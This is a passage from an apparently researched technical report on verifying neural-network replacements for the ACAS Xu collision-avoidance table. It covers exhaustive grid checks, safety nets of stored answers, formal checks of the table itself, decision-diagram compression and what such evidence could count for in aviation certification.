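Running the network on every grid point shows what it does at those points, while the box method shows what it can do between them. Neither guarantee implies the other, although the box method's sounds stronger.

Suppose the table gives strong right, weak right and strong right at three neighbouring grid points. A network that advises strong right at all three is wrong at the middle point, but it still passes the box test on both sides because each box has a corner where the table gives strong right. With three inputs, the box test can miss an error at a grid point in the same way if each of the eight boxes around it has another corner where the table gives the network's advisory. Running the network at every grid point would catch the error.

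Conversely, the table may call for clear of conflict at two neighbouring points, and the network may agree at both but advise a strong left turn somewhere between them. A run over the grid would miss this error, but the box test would catch it. The error doesn't matter in the system that Christensen and colleagues built, because the network never receives an input between grid points.

Rounding can make an encounter look safer than it is. In the example from the first section, the intruder was five degrees to the left of the ownship's nose, and the aircraft would pass about 350 feet apart if neither turned. The HCAS grid has directions every nine degrees, so the system rounds five degrees to nine. At nine degrees, the aircraft would pass about 630 feet apart, too far to count as a near mid-air collision. The system is guaranteed only to give the table's answer for the rounded encounter, though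 the table may well advise a turn in both cases because its scores allow for uncertainty.

A table lookup that rounds to the nearest grid point has the same weakness. Jia and Rinard consider this acceptable because Julian and colleagues found in simulations that such lookups avoid collisions effectively. Christensen and colleagues call their rounding a deliberate departure from the original systems and leave a guarantee for continuous regions to future work.

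Rounding also removes the smooth scores between grid points, which may have helped networks outperform the table in some simulations. A network that runs only on grid points is a compressed table and never has to generalise to other inputs.

As a compromise, Jia and Rinard suggest rounding inputs to a finer grid than the table's and letting the network supply the values at the new points. Engineers could still run the network on every state and check hand-written properties. But they could no longer check full agreement with the table, which has no entries at the new points, unless they computed a finer table or decided how to interpolate the existing one.

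Both kinds of safety net also check only the best-scoring advisory in a single state. Damour and colleagues' networks output scores, but these can be inaccurate even where the best advisory is correct, and the errors may change the advice when the sensors are noisy.

### Safety nets at full scale

HCAS fixes the speeds of both aircraft. Christensen and colleagues estimate that covering the full ACAS Xu range of speeds and distances at a similar grid spacing would take about 1.2 billion states per network, roughly 22,000 times as many as the 53,792 in an HCAS network. For ACAS Xa, the vertical system, they estimate 130 million states per network, about 32 times as many as for VCAS.

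Running the networks on that many states is feasible. Forty networks would have 48 billion states in total, and one processor could run them all in about six hours at the speed of Jia and Rinard's small network. Memory is the harder problem. If the networks were still wrong in 0.35% of states, the safety net would hold about 168 million entries. Each entry would need 21 bytes even in the compact format, because its coordinates would include two more speeds. The total would be 3.5 GB, which is more than the 2.4 GB prototype table that the networks were meant to replace.

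The tables that Boniol and colleagues studied are much coarser than this, with 449 million states in all. With an error rate of 0.35%, the safety net would have about 1.6 million entries and take up 33 MB, which is small enough for older aircraft computers. But nobody appears to have trained networks that accurate on these tables. At the 95.4% agreement rate that Christensen and colleagues quote for the retrained networks of Damour and colleagues, the safety net would take up about 430 MB, nearly as much as a plain list of the best advisories at one byte per state.

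## Is the table itself right, and could it be stored exactly?

A network that matches the table everywhere is only as safe as the table. The table gives the best advisories for a particular model of flight and a particular set of penalties. People chose both, so trust in the table depends on how well they chose and how thoroughly they tested the result.

### How the table earned its standing

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how engineers developed and tested the ACAS X family. (Its lead author is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the Reluplex study.) Engineers took nine months of radar tracks from much of the continental United States, picked out close encounters between aircraft, and fitted two probability models to them. One model generates the starting positions and speeds of an encounter, and the other generates what the aircraft do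 next. Together they can produce millions of realistic encounters for testing. The Markov decision process behind the table is simpler, because it assumes that the intruder accelerates at random, with no preferred direction, and that the pilot responds after a random delay. Testing on the more realistic encounters can therefore expose mistakes that come from the simpler model.

The costs set how much safety to trade for fewer alerts, and the physics of flight doesn't determine them. Flight Safety Foundation quotes a speaker on ACAS X who pointed out that designers could build a perfectly safe system that alerted pilots all the time. The developers spent 15 months repeatedly adjusting and simulating the logic.

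The airliner version, ACAS Xa, was flight-tested next. It flew 279 scripted encounters and then spent nine months on aircraft across the United States, which revealed faults in its traffic alerts and tracking. ACAS Xu flew on NASA's Ikhana aircraft in 2014, according to Julian and colleagues, and AIN's *ACSS Among Teams Advancing Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aircraft* (2017) reports plans for further flights that summer. Scripted flights must keep the aircraft safely apart, so they mainly show whether the simulators are realistic, and most of the evidence about collisions comes from simulation.

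Committees of regulators, manufacturers, operators, and pilots' and controllers' unions then reviewed the results and agreed on a standard. The first standard for ACAS Xu was DO-386 (sUAS News, *The New ACAS Xu MOPS DO-386*, 2021). These standards specify both the logic and the required performance.

The table has a good record by the standards of safety engineering, and a far better one than most training data. But simulations only sample encounters, so they can miss states where the table gives bad advice.

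### Checking a table against the laws of motion

A more direct test is whether each advisory in the table would keep the aircraft apart. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, applied this test to a development version of ACAS Xa, working with the team building it. Its table gives vertical advice and has about 649 billion grid states, too many to trace every possible flight from each one. The researchers instead worked out a safe region for each advisory, meaning the set of intruder positions and speeds for which following the advisory prevents a near mid-air collision.

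Take an ownship in level flight that receives the advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes that the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity or more, a = 8 ft/s², until the aircraft reaches that rate. If the pilot responds at once, the lowest path that complies has height

h(t) = ½at² for the first 3.1 seconds, and then h(t) = 25t − 39

Suppose an intruder at the same altitude is flying straight at the ownship, and they close at 800 feet per second. The ownship must be at least 100 feet higher by the time the intruder is within 500 feet horizontally. By the formula, the ownship gains 100 feet in about 5.6 seconds, so the climb is safe if the intruder starts more than about 4,950 feet away. If the intruder started 4,000 feet away, the ownship would gain only 70 feet in time, and the advisory would come too late.

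The team then proved the regions correct with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. In simplified form, the theorem is

start ∧ L → [((new advisory; ?L ∪ keep the old one); fly)*] no collision

L means the intruder is in the safe region of the current advisory. The test ?L allows a new advisory only if it meets that condition, ∪ means "or", and the star allows any number of repetitions. The square brackets mean the conclusion holds after every possible run. If the encounter starts in a safe region and the system issues only advisories that pass the test, the aircraft never have a near mid-air collision.

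The theorem doesn't mention the score table, so it remains valid when the table changes. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses the theorem. The original proof took hundreds of hours of human effort, according to *Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners* (2022), which derives the boundaries of such regions automatically. The theorem assumes that the intruder flies straight, but *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) extends the approach to an intruder that makes its own decisions and may get in the way.

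### What the comparison found

Once the regions are known, checking a grid state takes only arithmetic. Jeannin and colleagues counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test and another available advisory would have passed. With a three-second pilot delay, they found 15.2 billion counterexamples, or 2.3% of all states. The other 97.7% includes states in which no advisory passed, so not all of those states were safe.

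The true share of counterexamples may be higher. A longer study, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016), reports almost the same number of counterexamples but explains that this check covered only the about 196 billion states in which the previous advisory was clear of conflict. Counterexamples make up nearly 8% of those states.

Most of these counterexamples are not dangerous. The test assumes that the pilot follows one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it if necessary. The 2016 study therefore added a more lenient test, which an advisory passes if a later advisory can still prevent the collision. This left between 32 million and 899 million counterexamples, or at most 0.14% of the table, depending on how quickly the pilot was assumed to respond and how hard the aircraft could accelerate.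 In another 11 to 14 billion states, no advisory passed even the lenient test.

In one case that failed the stricter test, the ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute. The intruder is 600 feet higher, 4,000 feet away, and descending at 1,500 feet per minute. If both continue, the ownship passes about 560 feet above the intruder 20 seconds later. The table advises the pilot not to climb. If the pilot levels off at once and no further advisory follows, the vertical gap shrinks to about 30 feet. The ACAS X developers had found the same behaviour in simulation and were already correcting it.

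In one case that failed the lenient test, both aircraft are descending, with the intruder 300 feet higher and descending faster. The table advises the ownship to maintain its descent. By the time the pilot can respond to a second advisory, even the fastest descent available is too slow to escape. An early climb would have avoided the collision.

These results concern vertical advice in an unfinished version for airliners, so the percentages don't apply to the horizontal tables of ACAS Xu. But the results show that a carefully optimised table can contain advice worse than an available alternative. No comparable analysis of the ACAS Xu tables appears to have been published.

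The comparison also covers only grid states, which is why Jeannin and colleagues call it a thorough test and not a verification. ACAS Xa interpolates between the scores at neighbouring states, and this can produce an advisory that is best at none of them. Here is an invented example with the highest score best:

| | Left grid point | Halfway | Right grid point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 10 | 5 | 0 |
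| Descend | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Level off | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Levelling off scores best halfway between the two ends, although the table recommends it at neither end. A box test like the one Damour and colleagues used accepts only advisories that score best at a corner, so it would reject a network that copied this interpolation perfectly.

### A diagram that holds every answer

If the table is the reference, a smaller, exact copy would remove the need to measure a network's errors. Boniol and colleagues made such a copy with binary decision diagrams, which represent a function as a series of yes-or-no tests.

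Their example is a function of three bits, (x and y) or (y and z). It equals 1 when y is 1 and at least one of x and z is 1. A full decision tree that tests x, then z, then y needs seven tests: one of x, two of z and four of y. Many of them are redundant:

- If x and z are both 0, the answer is 0 whatever y is, so that test of y can go.
- In the other three cases the answer is simply the value of y, so one shared test can replace three.
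- If x is 1, both values of z now lead to that same test, so there is no need to test z.

Three tests remain, one for each bit. The number depends on the order of the bits, and testing x, then y, then z takes four. For a given order, the fully reduced diagram is unique.

To apply this to ACAS Xu, Boniol and colleagues numbered the grid values of each state variable and wrote the numbers in binary. Distance, direction and heading take six bits each, and the two speeds and τ take four each, making 30 in all. Each of the five possible previous advisories has its own diagram.

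Neighbouring grid states usually have the same advisory. Where all the states in a block have the same strong-right-turn advisory, the diagram leaves out tests of the bits that distinguish them. Where the same pattern of advisories appears in several parts of the table, the diagram stores it once. Ordinary binary numbers can obscure such patterns, because going from 7 to 8 changes all four bits, from 0111 to 1000. The team used Gray code, in which consecutive numbers differ by a single bit, so 7 is 0100 and 8 is 1100.

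Software then searched for a good order of tests. For the table used after a strong right turn, this reduced the diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638.

### Size and speed

The finished diagrams gave the table's advisory in every grid state, which the team confirmed by running the generated code on all of them.

| Previous advisory | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|
| Clear of conflict | 944 MB | 2.7 MB |
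| Weak left | 944 MB | 1.8 MB |
| Weak right | 944 MB | 1.8 MB |
| Strong left | 944 MB | 2.8 MB |
| Strong right | 944 MB | 2.8 MB |

Together, the five diagrams take up about 12 MB, a tenth of what older aircraft computers can hold. Part of the saving comes from discarding the scores. Three bits are enough to identify one of five advisories, so a plain list of the best advisory for each entry would need about 34 MB per table. Each diagram is 12 to 19 times smaller than that list, which is a fairer measure of how much space its structure saves.

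On a desktop computer, an average lookup took 0.45 microseconds with the diagram, 1.6 with a network and 123 with the table. On one small embedded board, the average was 7.4 microseconds for the diagram and 514 for the network. The worst cases on that board were much slower, at 5.8 milliseconds for the diagram and 16.4 for the network. On a programmable chip, the diagram's worst case was only 2.2 microseconds. The network timings are somewhat doubtful, since the shortest on the desktop is 9 nanoseconds, too little time for about 13,000 multiplications. Even so, the diagram is much faster than the network on the embedded boards.

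### What goes missing with the scores

A diagram returns only the winning advisory, and ACAS Xu often needs the scores of the others. With several intruders, the system finds each advisory's worst score across all of them and picks the advisory whose worst score is best. In this invented example, one intruder is on each side:

| | Intruder on the left | Intruder on the right | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
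| Strong right | −5 | −60 | −60 |
| Strong left | −60 | −5 | −60 |
| Clear of conflict | −20 | −20 | −20 |

The system issues the advisory "clear of conflict". Two lookups in a diagram would return "strong right" and "strong left", and would not show that a third option is better than both.

Boniol and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that their diagrams support encounters with one intruder. Even these encounters can require scores, for example when the sensors are noisy. If the intruder also carries a collision-avoidance system, it may send a message such as "do not turn left". Katz, Moss and colleagues explain that ACAS X applies this instruction by adding large penalties to the forbidden turns, and must then select the best of the remaining advisories.

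Adding the scores would take roughly 15 more bits and make the diagrams much larger. As one remedy, Boniol and colleagues suggest handling the large clear-of-conflict regions separately and using the space this frees.

### The ten properties, checked on the tables

The diagrams also make it easy to check properties of the table. The software combines the table's diagram with two others, one for the states a property covers and one for the outputs it forbids. If no state satisfies all three, the property holds. Any state that does is a counterexample. The team confirmed in the original tables that the violations were real.

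The results for the ten Reluplex properties are below, next to the findings for the networks. Each table goes by its previous advisory.

| Property | Tables | Networks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fails for clear of conflict, strong left and strong right | Holds on all 45 |
| 2 | Fails for the same three | Violated on most |
| 3, 4 | Hold for all five | Hold on the 42 first tested |
| 5 | Fails for weak right and strong right | Holds on the one tested (clear of conflict) |
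| 6 | Holds for all five | Holds on the one tested |
| 7 | Fails for weak left and weak right | Violated on the one tested (clear of conflict) |
| 8 | Holds for weak left | Violated on the one tested (weak left) |
| 9, 10 | Hold for all five | Hold on the one tested for each |

The comparison supports a weaker claim than Boniol and colleagues' conclusion that several properties proved on networks are false of the tables. Property 5 fails in the table only for previous advisories that the network proof didn't cover, and it holds for the one the proof did cover. Property 7 holds in the table for clear of conflict, where the network violates it. Property 8 also holds in the table but fails on the network.

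That leaves property 1 as the only one that appears to hold on the networks and fail in the table for the same previous advisory. But properties 1 and 2 concern the score for clear of conflict, and the diagrams contain no scores, so the team must have restated both. Their paper doesn't explain how. The two properties cover the same region and have identical results in all five tables, so both may have become "the advisory is clear of conflict". The original property 1 only sets a threshold for a score, but a table could violate this restated version by containing a turn advisory where a turn is reasonable.

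These are also probably not the tables the prototype networks learned from, so a difference could come from a revised table instead of a training error. "Holds" here refers only to grid states. Property 5 covers a 0.3-degree range of headings, while the grid headings are about nine degrees apart, so the check may have involved very few states.

The team added an eleventh property, which requires the advisory to be clear of conflict when the intruder is behind the ownship and no faster. It holds in all five tables. They present being able to check this property as an advantage of diagrams, since it compares two speeds and network tools usually set separate limits on each input. But "no faster" is a linear inequality, which a solver built on the simplex method can also handle.

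### Which should count as the truth?

When a table violates a property, either could be wrong. Boniol and colleagues ask whether the table or the higher-level properties correctly describe the system, and leave the question open.

There are reasons to trust the table over the ten properties. The table was tuned and tested for years and is part of an agreed standard, while a few researchers wrote the properties to demonstrate a solver. Those researchers decided that violations of property 2 were acceptable. A short rule about distant intruders can easily omit a situation that the table's optimisation covered.

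The case against treating the table as the truth is that no error in it could then ever be found. The table that advised a climbing pilot to level off into an intruder's path was also carefully optimised. Jeannin and colleagues could recognise the mistake because their standard didn't depend on that table's costs or probabilities. In an earlier study, *Analyzing the Next Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2014), von Essen and Giannakopoulou calculated the probability of undesirable events from a Markov decision process like the one behind the table. Jeannin and colleagues point out in their 2016 paper that this analysis inherits many of the design's assumptions.

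The table is the right reference for deciding whether a network is a faithful copy, but judging whether the advice is good requires properties that are justified independently of the table. Safe regions meet this requirement because they follow from the equations of motion and the definition of a near mid-air collision. Most of the ten properties rest on somebody's judgement of what advice is sensible, so a violation is a reason to examine the state where it occurs. Boniol and colleagues could extract every such state from their diagrams, but they don't discuss whether the table's advice in those states is reasonable.

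### Is the network still needed?

Anyone who can check a network at every grid state already has the correct answer for each one. If those answers fit in 12 MB, they could be stored directly, and using a network instead seems only to add errors and the work of finding them.

A network has a real advantage over the diagrams because it provides scores, but checks that it fully agrees with the table cover only the winning advisory, and networks are less reliable about the lower-ranked ones. Exact scores can sometimes be compressed too. Engineers compressed an early ACAS Xa table by using the fact that many states have identical scores and by halving the precision of each number, with no appreciable loss. Julian and colleagues report that this compression was enough for the vertical tables but not for the much larger horizontal ones.

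A table of scores can be interpolated, as ACAS Xa does, so a network isn't needed to make scores vary smoothly between grid points. A network also loses this smoothness if the system rounds its inputs.

The best reason to keep a network is that the aircraft can carry it without the table it is checked against. A computing centre can store the full table from the dynamic programming, before engineers thinned it out, and compare the network with every entry. Exact methods might still compete, because the size of a decision diagram depends on how complicated the boundaries between advisories are, as well as on the number of states. Newer kinds of diagram may be even smaller. *Explaining Control Policies through Predicate Decision Diagrams* (2025) combines the readable tests of decision trees with the shared branches of binary diagrams. Nobody appears to have tried either kind on the full-size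 ACAS Xu table.

A large enough table is impossible to compute. A single table for two intruders at once, instead of combined separate scores, would have to include the second intruder's distance, direction, heading, speed and τ. On the present grid, that would multiply the 449 million states by about 7.5 million, to more than 3 × 10¹⁵. A network could still accept those inputs, but there would be no complete table to check it against.

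## What would this evidence count for in certification?

Before a neural network could replace the ACAS Xu table on a certified aircraft, a manufacturer would have to show a regulator that the network meets its requirements. Agreement with the table in every grid state is unusually strong evidence, but no finished standard yet explains how to use it.

### The rules in late 2026

EUROCAE and SAE International, another standards body, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write standards for machine learning in aviation. Its main document will be called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. In August 2025, the two bodies planned to publish it in June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but *WG-114*, EUROCAE's web page for the European half of the committee, still listed it as a draft in late October 2026.

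The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published a concept paper that lists objectives for machine-learning systems and suggests ways to meet them. In Issue 02, the current version, EASA says that applicants can work from these objectives until formal rules exist, but that the objectives are not yet definitive guidance. A proposed Issue 03, which EASA (2026) opened for comment in June, adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous systems.

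The FAA, the American regulator, starts from individual projects. It agrees with each applicant on what evidence to provide and records the agreement in an "issue paper". Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, describe an approved issue paper for a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Like the ACAS Xu networks, the network replaces a conventional method that needs more computing resources. But Collins deliberately chose a low-risk function, rated Level D, and the pilot decides whether to follow the suggestion.

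| Document | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| DO-386 / ED-275, the ACAS Xu standard | Published in December 2020 |
| ED-324 / ARP6983 | Draft, due on 31 December 2026; supporting documents due in June 2027 |
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Published in March 2024; not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Draft; comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| EASA's NPA 2025-07, specifications for trustworthy AI | Proposal, published in November 2025 |
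| FAA roadmap for AI safety assurance | Published in 2024; a strategy, not a set of requirements |
| FAA issue paper for the Collins network | Approved for that function |

A collision-avoidance network may be too critical for regulators to accept soon, however good the evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues quote EASA as saying it will initially accept machine learning only in components below Levels A and B. Christensen and colleagues say that a wrong ACAS X advisory could have catastrophic results, which suggests Level A, although the level would depend on a safety assessment of the whole aircraft. The FAA has sponsored research on more critical systems, including *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), but that report carries a notice that it is not FAA policy.

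### What the ACAS Xu standard covers

DO-386 covers much more than choosing one of five turn advisories. According to Christensen and colleagues, it requires the system to track head-on intruders from 14 nautical miles away. The system's advisories tell the aircraft to turn towards a particular track angle, and it can combine them with vertical advice. It must also handle reversals and coordinate with other aircraft. A network that matched the horizontal table perfectly would therefore replace only one part of the system, and a manufacturer would have to show that the rest still worked with it.

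No regulator appears to have approved a neural version of ACAS Xu. In 2026, Christensen and colleagues still treated certification as a future goal and presented their own networks as a demonstration of the method.

### The argument, step by step

In *Toward the certification of safety-related systems using ML techniques*, Gabreau, Gauffriau and colleagues (2022) worked out how a manufacturer might argue for certifying a neural ACAS Xu. They used an assurance case, an argument that divides a claim into smaller ones until each rests on a piece of evidence. They based the case on a draft of the joint standard, and they warn that it is their own interpretation and may need to change.

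In Christensen and colleagues' summary, the core of the argument is that the table is the formal specification, so exact agreement with it counts as complete requirements-based verification. The safety net corrects any disagreement. The argument also requires that the training data come from the table and that the network on the aircraft behave like the one engineers tested.

| Step | Evidence so far | What is missing |
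|---|---|---|
| The table is the requirement | An agreed standard, backed by simulations and flight tests | Proof that the table's advice is safe |
| The training data come from the table | Direct copies of the HCAS and VCAS tables | A public, repeatable example using the tables in the standard |
| Engineers check agreement | Every grid state of HCAS and VCAS; many boxes of ACAS Xu | Full coverage of ACAS Xu |
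| The safety net corrects disagreements | Released code and stored answers for HCAS and VCAS | A full-size version that fits in an aircraft's memory |
| The aircraft's version behaves like the trained one | Tests on a desktop computer | Tests on the aircraft's computer, with its sensors |

A manufacturer could cite DO-386 for the first step and rely on the committees that approved the table to have checked its quality. That would be normal practice under DO-178C, but any bad advice in the table would then pass through every later step.

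The assurance case would have to justify testing the networks on their training data. For safety-related systems, EASA wants the test data to have no points in common with the training data, but Christensen and colleagues train and test on the same grid states. EASA makes an exception for surrogate models, which imitate a more detailed model. It lets applicants generate all their test data from the detailed model instead of collecting real data, but it doesn't mention testing on the training data. A better defence is that separate test data are used to estimate how a network handles unseen inputs, and there are no unseen inputs here. EASA might well accept this argument, but its guidance doesn't state that it would.

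For the agreement step, *DEEL certification workgroup* (Pagetti, 2022), by one of Gabreau's co-authors, lists several solvers and a purpose-built ACAS Xu simulator among the project's results. The simulator is a useful addition because it lets engineers compare the network with the table over whole encounters.

The safety net is conventional software, so engineers can trace its code to requirements in the usual way. Christensen and colleagues also provide a manifest, a file that lists which inputs each network and each set of stored answers covers. Automatic checks can then find inputs that are not covered or are covered by two networks.

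### Is the generalisation gap really zero?

Under EASA's objective LM-04, an applicant should provide "quantifiable generalisation bounds". The generalisation gap is the difference between a model's error rate during development and its error rate in operation. If the gap is small, good test results are a reliable guide to how the model will perform in flight.

Statistical learning theory can put an upper limit on this gap. One formula in EASA's paper says that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

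gap < √[(d · ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n]

Here n is the number of training examples, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how complicated a pattern the model can fit. More data lowers the limit, and a more flexible model raises it.

For networks like these, the limit is too high to be useful. An HCAS network with three hidden layers of 100 nodes has about 21,000 weights and biases. As a rough illustration, if d equals this number (the true value is probably higher), then with 53,792 training examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives a limit of 0.80. As far as the formula shows, a network that made no errors in training could still be wrong up to 80% of the time in flight. A VCAS network has about 42,000 weights and biases and four million training examples, and its limit is still 0.23. The formula also assumes that the training data are a random sample of what the system will encounter, but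 these networks were trained on a regular grid.

Christensen and colleagues replace this estimate with an exact result. They conclude that the generalisation gap is zero, because the safety net corrects every error on the grid.

Checking every grid state shows the share of states in which a network is wrong, but its error rate in flight can differ because aircraft encounter some states far more often than others. The HCAS networks are wrong in 0.35% of grid states. If aircraft spent 5% of their time in those states (an invented figure), the networks alone would be wrong 5% of the time in flight, which is 4.65 percentage points higher. With the stored answers, both error rates are zero on the grid, whichever states the aircraft encounter.

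"Error" here means disagreement with the table after rounding, and in flight the rounding can be large. Rounding to the HCAS grid can shift the apparent position of an intruder 4,500 feet away by more than 600 feet.

The original implementations interpolate between grid points, so they may give different advice from the rounded system in the same encounter. The error rate measured against the original implementations is probably above zero, but Christensen and colleagues don't report it. A manufacturer could estimate the difference by running both versions through realistic simulated encounters and counting how often their advice differs and how often that leads to a near mid-air collision.

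Proposed Issue 03 would split LM-04 into a limit that applicants set in advance and a check after training. Christensen and colleagues claim only the check, because the limits from learning theory remain too loose. A manufacturer could try to claim the advance limit as well, since the design guarantees before training starts that the stored answers will correct every error on the grid.

### What the exhaustive check shows about the requirements

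Christensen and colleagues say that the same check helps meet ten other EASA objectives. The most important are LM-10, requirements-based verification of the trained model, and IMP-11, the same verification once the model is part of the system that will use it.

The evidence for LM-10 is strong because engineers test the main requirement in every grid state. They don't have to make the usual argument that they chose enough test cases. However, the trained networks alone fail that requirement, and only the combined system meets it. EASA expects applicants to justify such discrepancies, and the safety net would be the justification. A manufacturer could avoid the discrepancy by requiring exact agreement only of the combined system and giving the network a weaker requirement, such as making few enough errors for the stored answers to fit in memory.

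The claim for LM-12, which concerns how stable the output is under small input fluctuations such as sensor noise, is less convincing. Christensen and colleagues argue that checking every grid state covers this objective. But checking the states separately shows only that each advisory matches the table, and the table's own advice might alternate between left and right turns as a noisy measurement moves between neighbouring states. Engineers could look for such patterns by comparing the saved results for neighbouring states, though Christensen and colleagues report no such comparison.

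Inputs outside the grid are easier to handle because a range check detects them. Christensen and colleagues leave the response to the surrounding system.

For IMP-11, EASA expects tests on the computer that will run the network in service, and further tests with the network connected to the rest of its subsystem, including the sensors. Christensen and colleagues ran their tests on a desktop workstation. Repeating their method on an aircraft computer could meet the first part of IMP-11, but the published results do not. Their list of objectives also leaves out IMP-06 and IMP-07, which cover changes to the network on its way to the aircraft and differences between the two computers.

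### Moving the network to the aircraft

A trained network usually goes through several changes before it can run on an aircraft. Engineers remove the parts used only in training, convert the file to another format and may represent its numbers differently. A different mathematical library can also change how the computer rounds results. Any of these changes can alter a close decision.

As a result, if the aircraft's computer gives a wrong advisory in a state where the workstation gave the right one, the safety net has no stored answer to correct it.

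The remedy is to run the full check on the same type of computer the aircraft uses and build the safety net from those results. EASA does not require a separate analysis of differences between computers if applicants verify all the model's properties on the final one. The extra work seems manageable. Boniol and colleagues measured an average of 514 microseconds per network evaluation on a small embedded board. At that speed, one board could check all 449 million states of their tables in under three days.

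Timing needs more work, because the published averages don't show that the full system would run fast enough. Christensen and colleagues report average times of about 20 microseconds for HCAS and 46 for VCAS on a desktop processor, and conclude that this leaves plenty of time in a system that updates once a second. But those times are for a single evaluation, and the full ACAS Xu system may need hundreds every second. Engineers also have to plan for the longest time an evaluation could take, which EASA lists among the requirements for the deployed model. The slowest network evaluation on the embedded board took 16.4 milliseconds, and only about 60 evaluations of that length fit into a second. A faster processor may solve this.

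Tests with real sensors would cover behaviour that the exhaustive check leaves out, including how well the system handles noisy measurements when its networks output only the best advisory. Christensen and colleagues also assume narrower operating conditions than those in the standard: both aircraft broadcast their positions, the two systems do not coordinate, and a pilot judges whether each advisory is safe before following it. An unmanned aircraft that turns automatically would need evidence that does not assume a pilot's check.

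### Which tools would a regulator have to trust?

Engineers may also have to qualify their tools, which means showing that each tool is dependable enough for its task. Under EASA's objective LM-03, applicants are expected to state how much they rely on the training software and to qualify it accordingly. They hardly need to rely on it if they check the network exhaustively, because comparing the network with the table would reveal any errors caused by a fault in the software. The only consequence of such a fault would be a larger safety net.

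They do have to rely on the program that makes the comparison. If it skipped part of the grid or misread the table, it could miss errors. But the program is short, and a second team could write its own version and compare the results. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) says that AI-based tools may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. That advice does not cover programs that check neural networks, but the same reasoning would apply.

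Solvers are harder to qualify. Damour and colleagues' box method relies on a solver's report that no counterexample exists, and even the winner of the 2026 solver competition gave one wrong result. A manufacturer would have to qualify a large, complicated program or use one that produces proofs a simpler program can check. Otherwise, a false proof could do more harm than no proof, because the safety net covers the boxes a solver leaves undecided but not those it wrongly reports as verified.

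## Why do few other neural networks allow this?

A network is correct if it gives the right output for every input. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Pai (2025) writes this as f(x) = g(x) for all x, where f is the network and g is the true function, and notes that g is usually unknown. For the ACAS Xu networks, g is a table that engineers computed before training the networks.

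Besides the table, the networks had the advantages of few inputs, a bounded domain, a simple structure, and surroundings that a few equations describe well enough, each of which removes a different obstacle to verification.

### What each condition contributes

Without the score table, the engineers could still write properties by hand and prove them, as Katz and colleagues did. But they could not count a network's errors or build a safety net, because both require a record of the right answers. Most developers start from this position. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that a machine-learning system's intended behaviour emerges implicitly from training rather than from written requirements. The training examples are then the only record of what the network should have learned.

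Having few inputs makes a complete check affordable. An HCAS network takes a distance with 32 grid values and two angles with 41 each, and 32 × 41 × 41 = 53,792. Even small images are on a different scale:

| Input | Possible values |
|---|---|
| One HCAS network | 53,792 |
| The five later ACAS Xu tables together | 449 million |
| Greyscale image, 28 by 28 pixels | 256⁷⁸⁴, or about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ |
| Greyscale image, 224 by 224 pixels | 256⁵⁰¹⁷⁶, or about 10¹²⁰⁸³⁶ |

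The smaller image is the size of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a standard test set. The larger one comes from *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024), which studies an Airbus network that classifies images from a taxiing aircraft's camera as showing an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or none of these. A computer checking a trillion images a second since the Big Bang would have checked about 4 × 10²⁹ images by now.

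The number of possible inputs doesn't by itself rule out a proof, because a solver can cover infinitely many inputs at once if they form a simple region. But the proof is useful only if that region corresponds to a meaningful set of situations. In ACAS Xu, bounding the distance input between 250 and 400 feet describes a set of encounters that a pilot could picture. By contrast, if each pixel of a runway photograph may vary by a tenth of the brightness range, the resulting region contains the same photograph with some noise added, but probably not a photograph taken two metres to the left, because the edges of the runway have moved and the pixels along them have changed completely.

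A bounded domain gives "every input" a definite meaning. Christensen and colleagues could derive most of the limits on their networks' inputs from the ACAS X standards, and a few comparisons are enough to detect an input outside those limits. For a network that uses camera images, the limits concern conditions in the scene, which are not themselves inputs. *Certified ML Object Detection for Surveillance Missions* (Belcaid, Bonnafous and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that detects drones near sensitive sites. Its domain includes drones between 0.5 and 1 metre in size, times from 6 am to 10 pm, and light from sunny to slightly cloudy. The team translated some of these conditions into measurable ones, such as a range for the image's average brightness, but a foggy image can still fall within that range.

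A domain like this is also hard to cover with examples. In the original drone images, 70% of the objects were in a narrow area at the centre, but the system had to find drones anywhere in the picture. The team created new images with the drones moved towards the edges. The ACAS Xu table can't have this kind of gap, because dynamic programming fills in every entry.

The size and structure of the network matter less than they did in 2017. A solver has since proved properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, so *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) is too pessimistic as a general rule when it describes exact verification as intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. When the inputs form a small grid, engineers can run a network of any shape on every input. A small piecewise-linear network still helps greatly with proofs between grid points, particularly over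 wide regions, but of the five conditions it is the easiest to do without.

A model of the surroundings connects the network's output to what happens next. Puthumanaillam, Vora and colleagues, in *Assured Collision Avoidance for Learned Controllers*, describe an aircraft's motion with three equations:

x′ = x + v cos θ, y′ = y + v sin θ, θ′ = θ + u

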